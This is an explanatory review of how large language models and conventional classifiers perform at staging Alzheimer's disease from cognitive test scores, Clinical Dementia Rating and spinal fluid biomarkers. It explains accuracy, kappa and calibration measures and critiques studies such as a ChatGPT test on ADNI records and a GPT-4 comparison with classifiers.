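# Large language models for staging Alzheimer's disease from cognitive tests and biomarkers: accuracy and failures

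## The stages, the tests and how accuracy is measured

Alzheimer's disease is a progressive brain disease and the leading cause of dementia, a loss of mental ability severe enough to take away a person's independence. More than 55 million people worldwide have dementia. Doctors divide the progression to dementia into three stages: cognitively normal, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and dementia. They determine a patient's stage from interviews, tests of memory and thinking, and ratings of how the person copes at home. Measuring proteins in spinal fluid helps them identify the cause. Since 2023, researchers have given the same information to large language models and asked them for the stage. These programs, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word and can answer questions in ordinary language.

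The research is young. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, searched the peer-reviewed literature up to April 2026 and found only three studies of diagnosis. Two trained models on brain scans, and the third had models pull test scores out of clinical notes. (The search left out preprints, where machine-learning work usually appears first.)

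In April 2025 the European Commission approved lecanemab, a drug that clears amyloid protein from the brain, for people with MCI or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's disease. An eligible patient who is wrongly staged as normal, or as having more advanced dementia, may never be assessed for the drug.

### How a clinician reaches a stage

The stage depends on whether the person's thinking has measurably declined and whether they can still manage daily life alone. Someone who worries about their memory but performs normally for their age counts as cognitively normal. *Biomarker‐Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease* (Van Langenhove, Van Mossevelde and colleagues, 2026), a consensus of 31 Belgian experts, defines mild cognitive impairment (MCI) as a measurable decline in one or more areas of thinking, greater than age would explain, in someone who can still live independently.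 The standard criteria for dementia require impairment in at least two areas and a loss of everyday function.

The work-up starts with the patient's history and a second account from someone who knows the patient well, because people in cognitive decline often do not fully recognise it. A physical examination and a brief cognitive test follow, often in primary care. Blood tests can detect a thyroid disorder or a vitamin deficiency, and a brain scan can show a tumour, a bleed or old strokes. In early or doubtful cases, a neuropsychologist tests memory, attention, language, planning and spatial ability separately.

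Even then, the second question can remain unanswered. Van Langenhove and colleagues point out that the same cognitive profile disables one person but not another, depending on their earlier abilities, other illnesses, the help they have and how complicated their life is. For example, a man whose wife has always paid the bills won't show difficulty paying them.

Doctors look for the cause of impairment after establishing how severe it is. *Computerized decision support to optimally funnel patients through the diagnostic pathway* illustrates this with an invented patient, a 69-year-old woman with memory complaints. Cognitive and functional assessment first establishes how impaired she is, and her doctor could stop there. If the doctor also wants to know the cause, an MRI scan puts the probability of Alzheimer's disease at 0.55, and a spinal fluid test then raises it to 0.71.

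Researchers score a language model's answer against a reference diagnosis, the stage assigned by the patient's clinicians or the study's own panel. This diagnosis is an expert judgement with the uncertainties just described, and in some cohorts it was based partly on one of the ratings that researchers also give the model.

### The MMSE and the MoCA

The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) takes about ten minutes and is scored out of 30. A trained examiner asks the patient for the date and place, and has them repeat three words and recall them a little later, count backwards in sevens, name objects and copy a drawing. *Assessing Microstructural and Molecular Brain Changes in Early Cognitive Decline* uses a common set of bands: 24 or above is normal, 19 to 23 is mild dementia, 10 to 18 is moderate, and 9 or below is severe.

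Those bands do not include a category for MCI. O'Bryant, Waring and colleagues (2008), in *Staging Dementia Using Clinical Dementia Rating Scale Sum of Boxes Scores*, studied 1,577 people enrolled in Alzheimer's research in Texas. The 202 with MCI averaged 27.5 on the MMSE, well within the normal band, compared with 29.0 for healthy controls. Individual scores overlapped widely. MCI patients scored from 17 to 30, and patients with probable Alzheimer's disease from 0 to 30, so at least one person with that diagnosis had a perfect score. *Association of TDP-43 proteinopathy, cerebral amyloid angiopathy, and Lewy bodies*, a study of brain pathology that relies on the MMSE, notes that the test has poor sensitivity to MCI.

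The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) also runs from 0 to 30, and its designers intended it to detect patients whom the MMSE misses. Patients have to remember five words instead of three, draw a clock, and join up a trail of alternating numbers and letters, which tests planning. The designers set 26 as the lowest normal score. Later researchers have argued for a cut-off nearer 23, because 26 classifies many healthy older people as impaired. A score of 24 is therefore normal on the MMSE but impaired on the MoCA by the designers' cut-off.

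Age and schooling affect scores on both tests. In the MMSE norms that Crum and colleagues published for American adults in 1993, the median fell from 29 among people aged 18 to 24 to 25 among those aged 80 and over. People with at least nine years of schooling had a median of 29, while those with four years or fewer had a median of 22, which is below the usual cut-off even without disease. The MoCA's designers add only one point for anyone with 12 years of education or less, although schooling has a large effect. *Marital Status, Lifestyle and Dementia*, a nationwide survey in Taiwan, used a local test of mental state and counted scores above 24 as normal for people who could read and above 13 for those who could not. A prompt that gives a model the score without the patient's age and schooling omits information a clinician needs to interpret it.

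### The Clinical Dementia Rating

For the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), a clinician interviews the patient and, separately, someone close to the patient, then scores six areas. Three concern thinking (memory, orientation, and judgement and problem solving) and three concern daily life (community affairs, home life including hobbies, and personal care). The scores are 0 for no impairment, 0.5 for questionable, 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe impairment, except that personal care has no 0.5.

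The *CDR Scoring Rules* from the Knight ADRC, the Alzheimer's research centre at Washington University in St. Louis where the scale originated, tell the clinician to rate decline from the person's own usual level, and to count only decline due to cognitive loss, not to arthritis or depression. In principle this accounts for differences in schooling, since the rater compares each person, whether a retired professor or a retired farmhand, with their own past. It also means that the CDR already contains a clinical judgement, unlike a count of remembered words. Under the rules, a clinician who hesitates between two adjacent scores chooses the worse one. According to *Clinical dementia rating* (1997), such ratings also suffer less than cognitive tests from floor and ceiling effects, in which very ill or very able people bunch at the ends of a scale.

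The six scores are combined into two summaries. The global CDR can be 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3, and is calculated by an algorithm that gives memory the most weight. If at least three of the other five areas match the memory score, that score is the global CDR. If three or more are higher than the memory score, or three or more are lower, the global CDR generally takes their value instead. For example, a patient might score 0.5 for memory and orientation, 1 for judgement, community affairs and home life, and 0 for personal care. Three areas score 1, so the global CDR is 1, which means mild dementia. If the home life score were 0.5 instead, a difference that could easily arise between two careful clinicians, the global CDR would drop a category to 0.5.

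The sum of boxes is the total of the six scores, from 0 to 18. It needs no algorithm and registers smaller changes than the global score. O'Bryant and colleagues matched ranges of totals to global scores in half of their Texas sample, then tested the ranges on the other half, where they classified 93% of people correctly. They would have misclassified the patient above, whose total of 4.0 falls in the range for 0.5, while the algorithm gives 1. *Validity of the Clinical Dementia Rating Scale Sum of Boxes* applied the same method to 1,073 Mexican Americans and found lower limits from mild dementia upward.

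| Global CDR | Usual meaning | Sum of boxes, Texas sample | Sum of boxes, Mexican American sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Questionable or very mild dementia | 0.5–4.0 | 0.5–4.0 |
| 1 | Mild dementia | 4.5–9.0 | 4.5–8.0 |
| 2 | Moderate dementia | 9.5–15.5 | 8.5–13.0 |
| 3 | Severe dementia | 16.0–18.0 | 13.5–18.0 |

Most of the difficulty is in the row for 0.5, which covers both MCI and dementia. Knight ADRC's *CDR Scoring Table* labels it "very mild dementia", while *Mini Mental State Examination and Logical Memory scores* describes 0.5 as the score that people with MCI typically get. Of the 457 people in the Texas sample with a global CDR of 0.5, 196 had a diagnosis of MCI and 261 of Alzheimer's disease. The sum of boxes partly separates the two groups. With a cut-off of 2.5, O'Bryant and colleagues correctly classified 76.9% of such patients.

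### What spinal fluid can and cannot tell

Doctors draw cerebrospinal fluid (CSF), the liquid around the brain and spinal cord, with a needle in the lower back. Research on staging repeatedly uses three CSF measurements: amyloid-beta 42, phosphorylated tau and total tau. Amyloid-beta 42 is a protein fragment that clumps into plaques in the brain. The plaques trap it, so less reaches the fluid and a low value is abnormal. Phosphorylated tau is a chemically altered form of a protein that normally stabilises nerve cells. It forms tangles inside them, and its level in the fluid rises. Total tau also rises when nerve cells are injured, but it increases steeply after a head injury or a stroke and in Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease too.

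Laboratories prefer ratios to single values, partly because people differ in how much amyloid they produce. *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) accepts three CSF ratios as diagnostic: amyloid-beta 42 to amyloid-beta 40, phosphorylated tau to amyloid-beta 42, and total tau to amyloid-beta 42. Such ratios have a sensitivity and specificity of around 90% when compared with autopsy findings.

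Biomarkers detect pathology, which starts decades before dementia does. According to Van Langenhove and colleagues, about 16% of cognitively normal people are amyloid-positive at 60 and about a third at 80. Most of them will never develop dementia. A 65-year-old man with positive amyloid markers has an estimated 21.9% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, compared with 12.9% for a man of the same age without them. Jack and colleagues also found 252 people in an American autopsy database who had moderate or frequent plaques but whose CDR had been 0, meaning no dementia.

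Patients can also be at the MCI stage without having amyloid. In one clinic-based study that the Belgian consensus cites, amyloid scans were positive in about 65% of patients whose MCI mainly affected memory and in 25% of patients with other forms of MCI. Even when amyloid is present, another disease may be causing most of the impairment. Jack and colleagues describe an 89-year-old man with dementia and a positive amyloid scan, but with so little tau in the brain that Alzheimer's disease could not account for his condition. He probably had a second disease of the memory regions that has no specific marker.

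In the same criteria, biological severity has four stages, A to D. An abnormal CSF ratio places a patient at stage A or higher, but telling the stages apart requires a tau scan. Clinical severity is numbered separately, with 1 and 2 corresponding to normal cognition, 3 roughly to MCI, and 4 to 6 to mild, moderate and severe dementia. Jack and colleagues treat the two scales as "quasi-independent" because other brain diseases bring symptoms on early, while education or a resilient brain delays them.

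Experts disagree over who should be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. Writing for the Alzheimer's Association, Jack and colleagues hold that one abnormal marker of the right kind is enough to diagnose the disease in a person without symptoms, although they advise against testing such people outside research. Writing for the International Working Group in *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*, Dubois, Villain and colleagues (2024) reserve the diagnosis for people with both cognitive impairment and positive markers. They call most people with positive markers but normal cognition "at risk".

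The choice of definition doesn't change anyone's stage, so a cognitively normal person with amyloid is still cognitively normal under both. But the dispute can make study labels misleading, because many datasets label their third category "AD" when they mean dementia. A model that answers "Alzheimer's disease" for a cognitively normal 70-year-old with abnormal CSF would be right by the Association's definition but wrong by the dataset's label.

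### The cohorts, and three ways to use a model

Most of the patients in this research come from a few large cohorts. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) has followed volunteers in the United States and Canada since 2004, giving them repeated cognitive tests and scans and collecting CSF from many of them. The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools standardised records from Alzheimer's research centres across the United States. The Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS) publishes brain scans with clinical ratings from Washington University in St. Louis. The Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL) has followed older people in Perth and Melbourne since 2006.

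To test a language model on such data, researchers usually turn a patient's row in the table into a short text, such as "74-year-old woman, 12 years of schooling, MMSE 26, CDR sum of boxes 1.5", followed by the CSF values and a question asking which of the three stages applies. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains nothing else, and the model relies on its general training. In few-shot use, the researchers put some solved cases before the question, perhaps two or three patients from each stage with their diagnoses. These examples affect only that answer and don't change the model's internal parameters. In fine-tuning, the researchers do change the parameters, by training the model on hundreds or thousands of labelled patients. This makes it similar to a conventional classifier such as logistic regression or a random forest, although a conventional classifier learns the link between scores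 and stages from labelled patients alone.

Some papers also call a system "zero-shot" if it was fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on another. For example, Adiniaev and colleagues review a 2025 system by Chen and colleagues that had a zero-shot accuracy of 0.81 on OASIS. It had been fine-tuned on brain scans from ADNI, but not on any patients from OASIS.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a model stages 100 patients, of whom 40 are normal by the reference diagnosis, 40 have MCI and 20 have dementia.

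| Reference diagnosis | Model: normal | Model: MCI | Model: dementia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| MCI | 8 | 26 | 6 | 40 |
| Dementia | 0 | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 37 | 23 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model stages correctly. Here it stages 32 + 26 + 17 patients correctly, or 75%. A program that called everyone normal would score 40%. Jack and colleagues use the same measure for biomarkers and want at least 90% from a test that doctors use for diagnosis, but that figure is for a yes-or-no question about plaques, which is easier to get right by luck than a choice among three stages.

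Recall is the same calculation within one stage, the share of patients truly in that stage whom the model identified. In the table it is 80% for normal, 65% for MCI and 85% for dementia. The overall accuracy of 75% doesn't show the lower recall for MCI, the stage where models tend to fail. Accuracy also depends on the mix of patients in the sample. With the same three recalls, it drops to 72% in a sample of 20 normal people, 60 with MCI and 20 with dementia. Leaving out the MCI patients makes the task far easier, since this model never confuses normal with dementia. One of the brain-scan classifiers in the review by Adiniaev and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.94 on ADNI with three stages and 0.99 with only normal and dementia. Recall is also less certain in small groups. With 40 MCI patients, a measured recall of 65% is compatible with a true value from about 50% to 78%.

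A model could reach perfect recall for MCI by labelling everyone MCI, so recall needs to be read alongside precision, the share of the model's MCI answers that are correct. Here that is 26 of 37, or 70%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low. It is 0.68 for MCI, 0.80 for normal and 0.79 for dementia. Papers often report the plain average of the three, called macro-F1, which is 0.76 here and gives each stage equal weight however many people are in it.

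Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. The model answered "normal" 40 times, "MCI" 37 times and "dementia" 23 times. If it had given those answers at random, it would have matched the reference diagnosis in 16 + 14.8 + 4.6 = 35.4 patients on average. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (75 − 35.4) ÷ (100 − 35.4), or about 0.61. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

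Plain kappa counts every error equally, but calling a healthy person demented is a worse mistake than calling them mildly impaired. Weighted kappa penalizes larger errors more. Linear weights give a penalty of 1 for an error of one stage and 2 for an error of two stages; quadratic weights give 1 and 4. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the actual total penalty divided by the total expected from random answers. All 25 errors in the table are off by one stage, so the actual total is 25 with both weightings. Random answers would produce 47.4 one-stage errors and 17.2 two-stage errors, for a total penalty of 81.8 with linear weights and 116.2 with quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is therefore about 0.69 with linear weights and 0.78 with quadratic weights.

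The same hundred answers therefore yield a kappa of 0.61, 0.69 or 0.78 depending on the weights, so readers need to know which weights a paper used. Weighting is useful because it penalizes larger errors more. If the model had called the eight misjudged normal people demented, accuracy would still be 75% and plain kappa would rise only from 0.61 to 0.62, but quadratic kappa would fall from 0.78 to 0.62. For a human comparison, *Mini Mental State Examination and Logical Memory scores* cites a kappa of 0.80 for global CDR ratings of the same older people on two occasions.

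Unlike these measures, calibration takes the model's confidence into account. Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, or work it out from the probabilities behind its answer, and then check whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups the answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose the model was 90% confident about 60 of the 100 patients and right about 48 of them, and 70% confident about the other 40 and right about 27. The gaps are 10 and 2.5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2.5, or 7 points. A doctor who relied only on the 90% confidence answers would expect 6 mistakes among those 60 patients, but there would be 12.

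## The view that a general model can stage patients from a list of scores

The simplest way to stage patients with a language model is to type their results into a chatbot such as ChatGPT and ask for the stage. A clinic can do this without software of its own or data from past patients.

### The case for simply asking

A conventional classifier has to learn from labelled patients that a low MMSE score is a bad sign and a low CDR sum of boxes is a good one. A general model has already learned both facts from the textbooks, diagnostic criteria and research papers in its training text.

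That head start matters most when there are few labelled patients. Kearney, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular LLMs for Interpretable Few-Shot Alzheimer's Disease Prediction with Multimodal Biomedical Data*, tested whether several models could distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people using brain scan measurements, a genetic marker, age, sex and schooling, but no cognitive scores. Each model had four labelled patients to learn from. Logistic regression, random forests and two other conventional classifiers performed poorly with so few. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that the researchers hadn't trained further, reached an F1 of 0.66 with MRI, 0.65 with amyloid scans and 0.53 with tau scans. These scores are modest for a choice between two groups, and a hospital with hundreds of labelled patients would train a classifier on far more than four.

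A general model can also take an incomplete record as input. A logistic regression trained on twelve test scores needs all twelve, so someone has to estimate any missing score, whereas a prompt can leave it out. Hou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *AD-CARE*, regard incomplete records as the norm in real clinics, where advanced scans and biomarker tests are often unavailable.

Patients with no specialist nearby might gain the most. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Diagnose Alzheimer's Disease?*, imagine a health worker without specialist training entering whatever scan and test results are available. They cite an estimate that between 34% and 59% of older Americans may face a shortage of dementia specialists, and an exploratory study of only four cases in which ChatGPT's diagnoses matched those of two specialists.

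Finally, a language model can give reasons in plain language, which a doctor can check against the patient's file, whereas a random forest gives a label and a probability. But the reasons may be wrong even when the answer is right. Kearney and colleagues noticed that a model they had fine-tuned sometimes took high glucose use in the brain as evidence of Alzheimer's disease, when low use is the warning sign, and sometimes quoted another patient's values from the same prompt.

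Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, measured such errors on medical exam questions. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the written reasoning of a much larger one, DeepSeek-V3.2. Training raised the small model's accuracy from 74.7% to 84.1%, based on its most frequent answer over 64 attempts. But the share of its reasoning steps that an AI judge marked as factually wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. Two clinical experts, who checked 450 steps without knowing which model had produced them, found a smaller increase, of about 13 percentage points.

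DeepSeek-V3.2 is closer to what a doctor would use through a chatbot, and the two experts found errors in only 4.4% and 8.3% of its steps. At those rates, a seven-step explanation would contain at least one error about 27% to 45% of the time, if errors occur independently. These rates come from exam questions, so they could be higher or lower for staging a patient from a list of test scores.

### Turning a row of scores into a prompt

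A hypothetical patient is a single row in a research table. The FAQ column gives his score, from 0 to 30, on the Functional Activities Questionnaire, in which a relative rates his difficulty with everyday tasks.

| Age | Sex | Years of schooling | MMSE | MoCA | CDR sum of boxes | FAQ | CSF amyloid-beta 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | M | 16 | 27 | 22 | 1.5 | 3 | missing |

A short program can turn the row into a prompt:

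> The patient is a 71-year-old man with 16 years of schooling. His MMSE score is 27 out of 30 and his MoCA score is 22 out of 30. His CDR sum of boxes is 1.5 out of 18 and his Functional Activities Questionnaire score is 3 out of 30; on both, higher scores are worse. No spinal fluid results are available. Is he cognitively normal, or does he have mild cognitive impairment or dementia? Give one answer and your confidence from 0% to 100%.

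The man most likely has MCI. His MMSE score is normal, but his MoCA score is below even the lenient cut-off of 23. He manages nearly all his daily tasks, and his sum of boxes is below 2.5, the cut-off that O'Bryant and colleagues used to separate MCI from Alzheimer's disease.

Researchers differ in how much text they add to the scores. *ReSS* (2026), a method for training models to reason about tables, puts each column's value into a fixed sentence, so an MMSE of 27 becomes "The MMSE score is 27." *Dementia-R1* (2026), a system that predicts how patients will decline, adds only the visit date before the labels and numbers.

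*AD-Reasoning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and adds an interpretation. Its input text labels an amyloid-beta value of 858.30 pg/mL "normal", describes shrinkage of the hippocampus on a range from "mild" to "profound", and leaves out laboratory results that aren't clearly abnormal. The model therefore doesn't need to know the right cut-off for each laboratory. But part of the diagnosis then comes from the programmer's cut-offs, and a value just inside the normal range looks the same as one in the middle of it.

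The format of patient data can change a model's accuracy, so an accuracy figure applies to a model with a particular prompt. Kearney and colleagues gave models the same patient data as sentences and as small tables, with spinal fluid values among the biomarkers. With no examples in the prompt, sentences worked better. With eight examples, tables worked better, and several of the models that received sentences gave nearly everyone the more common diagnosis. GPT-4.1-mini performed well with both formats once it had examples.

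### ChatGPT on 9,300 records

Nguyen and colleagues tested the approach on 9,300 ADNI records from 1,480 people, most of whom had visited more than once. Doctors had labelled 3,577 of the records normal, 4,590 MCI and 1,133 Alzheimer's disease. The researchers used GPT-4-turbo through a paid ChatGPT account.

The researchers uploaded the records as a spreadsheet instead of writing a paragraph about each patient. The spreadsheet held twelve cognitive and functional scores, including the MMSE, the CDR sum of boxes and tests of word-list and story recall, and seven brain volumes from MRI. It had no MoCA scores or CSF values, and the list of inputs doesn't include age or schooling. ChatGPT had to label each record and state its confidence. In half of the runs, it also received 100 labelled records from each stage. The researchers ran each combination of prompt and inputs five times, clearing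 the chat history before every run, for a total of 30 runs.

They report results at several confidence thresholds. The table gives the results at the lowest and highest thresholds, with the spread across the five runs after the ± sign.

| Prompt and inputs | Accuracy, confidence 25% or more | Accuracy, confidence 75% or more | Calibration error, 25% or more | Calibration error, 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
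| No examples, MRI | 0.440 ± 0.085 | 0.427 ± 0.094 | 0.284 ± 0.093 | 0.433 ± 0.065 |
| No examples, cognitive tests | 0.546 ± 0.188 | 0.546 ± 0.175 | 0.194 ± 0.100 | 0.325 ± 0.135 |
| No examples, both | 0.706 ± 0.104 | 0.744 ± 0.110 | 0.129 ± 0.083 | 0.154 ± 0.115 |
| 300 examples, MRI | 0.470 ± 0.174 | 0.606 ± 0.056 | 0.162 ± 0.136 | 0.214 ± 0.040 |
| 300 examples, cognitive tests | 0.736 ± 0.137 | 0.809 ± 0.199 | 0.104 ± 0.092 | 0.143 ± 0.168 |
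| 300 examples, both | 0.835 ± 0.010 | 0.946 ± 0.001 | 0.087 ± 0.010 | 0.066 ± 0.001 |

Zero-shot staging from cognitive tests, the simplest form of the approach, was right 55% of the time on average, but accuracy varied greatly between runs. If the reported spread is a standard deviation, as is usual, a single run with the same model and patients could easily have scored anywhere from 36% to 73%. Adding labelled examples raised the average by 19 percentage points, although the runs still varied widely. Accuracy was both high and steady only when the model was given labelled examples, cognitive tests and MRI together.

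Labelling every record MCI would have scored 49%. Zero-shot ChatGPT scored lower than that with MRI alone and about five points higher with cognitive tests alone, a margin much smaller than the spread between runs. With examples and both kinds of data, it scored 34 points above the 49% baseline.

This comparison may understate how well ChatGPT did, because the sample may have had about equal numbers in each stage. A constant answer would then score only 33%. In every condition, the recall that Nguyen and colleagues report is within half a point of the accuracy. If they averaged recall over the three stages, the two figures would match this closely in a balanced sample, but should often differ in one that is half MCI and only 12% Alzheimer's disease. The paper doesn't mention balancing the sample, so the right baseline is uncertain.

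### What the 75% threshold removes

The accuracy of 95% applies only to answers that ChatGPT gave with at least 75% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues don't say what happened to the other records, but they almost certainly excluded them. If they had counted low-confidence records as failures, raising the threshold could not have raised accuracy, but in this condition accuracy rose from 0.835 to 0.946. They also didn't run ChatGPT again for each threshold, since five runs of each of the six conditions account for all 30 runs.

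They don't report how many records remained, but their other figures set rough limits. Even if every dropped answer was wrong, the remaining records can't be more than 0.835 ÷ 0.946, or 88%, of the total, so the threshold removed at least 12%. If half of the dropped answers were right, it removed a quarter. The correct answers had a median confidence of 78% in this condition, so at least half of them passed the threshold, and it therefore removed at most about 56% of the records. The 95% accuracy could describe anywhere from 4,100 to 8,200 records.

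A clinic could reasonably use a threshold to send patients whose stage is uncertain to a specialist. It would need to know how many patients it would be sending, and whether they are mostly the borderline cases that a non-specialist wanted help with.

The method also requires a confidence score that helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and in the zero-shot runs it helped little. With cognitive tests alone, accuracy was the same at both thresholds, while the calibration error rose from 19 to 33 points. Nearly half of the confident answers were still wrong. With MRI alone, the confident answers were slightly less accurate than the full set.

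Calibration was best with examples and both kinds of data. At the 75% threshold the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.6 points, and the largest gap in any band of confidence was 14 points. (The paper's discussion gives the largest gap as 0.005, but that is the spread between runs.)

### Whether ChatGPT read the file or ran code on it

GPT-4-turbo could take in at most 128,000 tokens at once. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The full spreadsheet has 9,300 rows and 19 columns of measurements, or 176,700 values, and most values need more than one token, so the model can't have read the whole file at once. Either the researchers split it into parts, which they don't mention, or ChatGPT processed it with code, since by then it could write Python code and run it on an uploaded file.

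Without examples, ChatGPT might have written a program from a few rules it made up, such as calling a record normal if the sum of boxes is 0. With 300 labelled records, it could have trained a random forest and reported the forest's output. In that case, the 95% would be the accuracy of a conventional classifier that a language model had set up, and the confidence scores would be the classifier's probabilities.

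Some of the results fit this explanation. If ChatGPT made up new rules in each run, its zero-shot accuracy would vary widely, as it did. A classifier trained on the same 300 records would give almost the same accuracy every time, as happened with both kinds of data. Adding brain volumes from MRI to the cognitive tests raised zero-shot accuracy by 16 points, which is surprising because brain volumes alone gave 44% and doctors determine the stage from cognition and daily function. ChatGPT may have handled the larger file differently. These results don't prove the explanation, but a transcript of the runs would show whether it is right. Until someone repeats the test with one patient per prompt and code switched off, it is weak evidence of how well the model can stage patients by reading scores.

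### Comparison with clinicians and with newer models

Nguyen and colleagues did not ask clinicians to stage the same records, and they did not train a conventional classifier on them. Their results therefore can't show whether a health worker would do better with ChatGPT than with a simple cut-off on one of the tests. For future work, they suggest comparing ChatGPT with Gemini and Llama 2, two other language models.

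A study of consensus diagnosis that Jiang and colleagues cite gives a rough human benchmark. Of 635 cases, 298 needed a conference call to settle the diagnosis. Individual raters agreed with the final diagnosis 78.3% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.50 overall and only 0.34 for MCI. A model that matches the reference diagnosis 95% of the time was therefore probably tested on easier patients or given inputs that overlap with the diagnosis, as the CDR does in ADNI.

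Newer models have done somewhat better without help. In March 2026 Hou and colleagues published results for eight general models released between May 2024 and about September 2025. They tested on 5,195 ADNI cases, of which 45% were MCI, and report accuracies for models working alone that range from 69% for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite to 77% for GPT-5-mini. Both are small, cheap versions of their makers' models, so larger and later ones may score higher.

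## The view that conventional classifiers do the job better

A patient's stage depends mostly on a few test scores, a rating of daily function and perhaps some protein levels, which all fit in one row of a spreadsheet. The case for conventional classifiers is that if the problem is how to weight these numbers and where to set their cut-offs, data from a few hundred labelled patients are a more direct source than the textbooks a language model was trained on.

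The trained classifier is also small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so a hospital doesn't have to send records to an outside company. It gives the same patient the same answer every time, whereas ChatGPT's zero-shot accuracy varied widely between Nguyen and colleagues' runs on the same records. Running costs are a weaker argument for classifiers, because language models are cheap to run too. Hou and colleagues spent between $2.77 and $70.32 in total per model to run a more elaborate system on their ADNI benchmark. The main expense of a classifier is collecting training data from patients with reliable diagnoses.

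### How a classifier turns scores into a stage

Logistic regression adds up weighted scores. Suppose a clinic has only the MoCA and the Functional Activities Questionnaire (FAQ). The model fixes the score for normal cognition at 0 and might learn these formulas for the other two stages (the weights are invented):

- MCI score = 12 − 0.5 × MoCA + 0.4 × FAQ
- Dementia score = 10 − 0.7 × MoCA + 0.9 × FAQ

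A man with a MoCA of 22 and an FAQ of 3 scores 0 for normal, 2.2 for MCI and −2.7 for dementia. The model raises *e* to the power of each score, which gives 1, 9.03 and 0.07, and divides each result by their total. The probabilities are about 10%, 89% and 1%, so the model classifies him as having MCI. Training adjusts the weights to make the training patients' diagnoses as probable as possible.

A doctor can check such a model by reading it. With an FAQ of 0, the boundary between normal and MCI falls at a MoCA of 24, and each extra FAQ point multiplies the odds of dementia versus normal by *e*^0.9, or about 2.5. But because the model is a weighted sum, a drop from 30 to 29 on the MoCA counts exactly as much as a drop from 23 to 22, unless someone adds a term to the formula.

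Decision trees don't have that restriction, because they sort patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the FAQ is above 5 and then whether the MoCA is below 24. A random forest trains hundreds of trees on different random samples of the patients and combines their votes. XGBoost, the best-known program for boosted trees, builds them in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The trees' small corrections add up to a score for each stage, which the program converts to probabilities as logistic regression does. One XGBoost model for staging, described below, used up to 544 rounds of trees, each at most three questions deep. That is too many trees to read, so researchers use SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs.

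*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which is meant to get similar accuracy from rules that a person can read. RRL uses random cut-offs to turn each score into yes-or-no conditions, then joins the conditions with "and" and "or" into rules, such as "MoCA below 24 and FAQ below 6". It gives each rule a weight for each stage and adds up the weights of the rules that the patient satisfies.

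Choosing the conditions is hard because a condition is either in a rule or not, while standard neural network training adjusts parameters by tiny amounts. During training, RRL therefore gives each condition a weight *w* between 0 and 1. In its basic form, it computes "and" as a product of terms 1 − *w*(1 − *h*), where *h* is 1 if the patient meets the condition and 0 otherwise. If *w* is 0, the term is always 1 and the condition has no effect. If *w* is 1, the term equals *h*, so a patient must meet the condition to satisfy the rule. RRL makes its predictions with weights rounded to 0 or 1, then uses the errors to adjust the unrounded weights. The finished model contains only the rounded weights, so a doctor can read the exact rules that produce its answer.

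### GPT-4 against five classifiers

The first direct comparison, *Can LLMs like GPT-4 outperform traditional AI tools in dementia diagnosis?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2023), tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 against logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and RRL.

One task was to predict whether patients with MCI would have dementia 48 months later. It used 606 ADNI patients, of whom 353 developed Alzheimer's dementia and 253 had not done so after at least 48 months. The models received 51 items per patient, including cognitive tests, a genetic marker and phosphorylated tau.

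The staging tasks used 375 patients from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing: 67 with normal cognition, 174 with MCI and 134 with dementia. One task was to separate dementia from the other two stages, and the other was to choose among all three. The researchers wanted private records because GPT-4's training data might have included ADNI data.

These patients were unusually hard to stage, because the hospital had included only people with an MMSE of at least 26. The dementia group averaged 27.2 on the MMSE and the normal group 28.7, though the MoCA separated them better (22.5 and 27.2). An ordinary memory clinic also sees dementia patients with an MMSE of 15, whom any method should recognise. The two sample records that Wang and colleagues print contain many cognitive tests but no CDR or other rating of daily function, although loss of function distinguishes dementia from MCI.

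The prompt listed each test with the patient's score and the maximum score, if there was one, then posed a multiple-choice question. It ended just before the answer letter, so GPT-4 had to answer without first working through the scores in writing. The researchers trained the classifiers on 90% of the patients and tested every model on the remaining 10%, so the classifiers had far more solved cases to learn from than few-shot GPT-4.

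| Model | ADNI, later dementia | Beijing, dementia or not | Beijing, three stages | Correct out of 38, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.820 | 0.737 | 0.553 | 21 |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 0.820 | 0.737 | 0.632 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.443 | 0.632 | 0.474 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.639 | 0.658 | 0.553 | 21 |
| Logistic regression | 0.803 | 0.684 | 0.526 | 20 |
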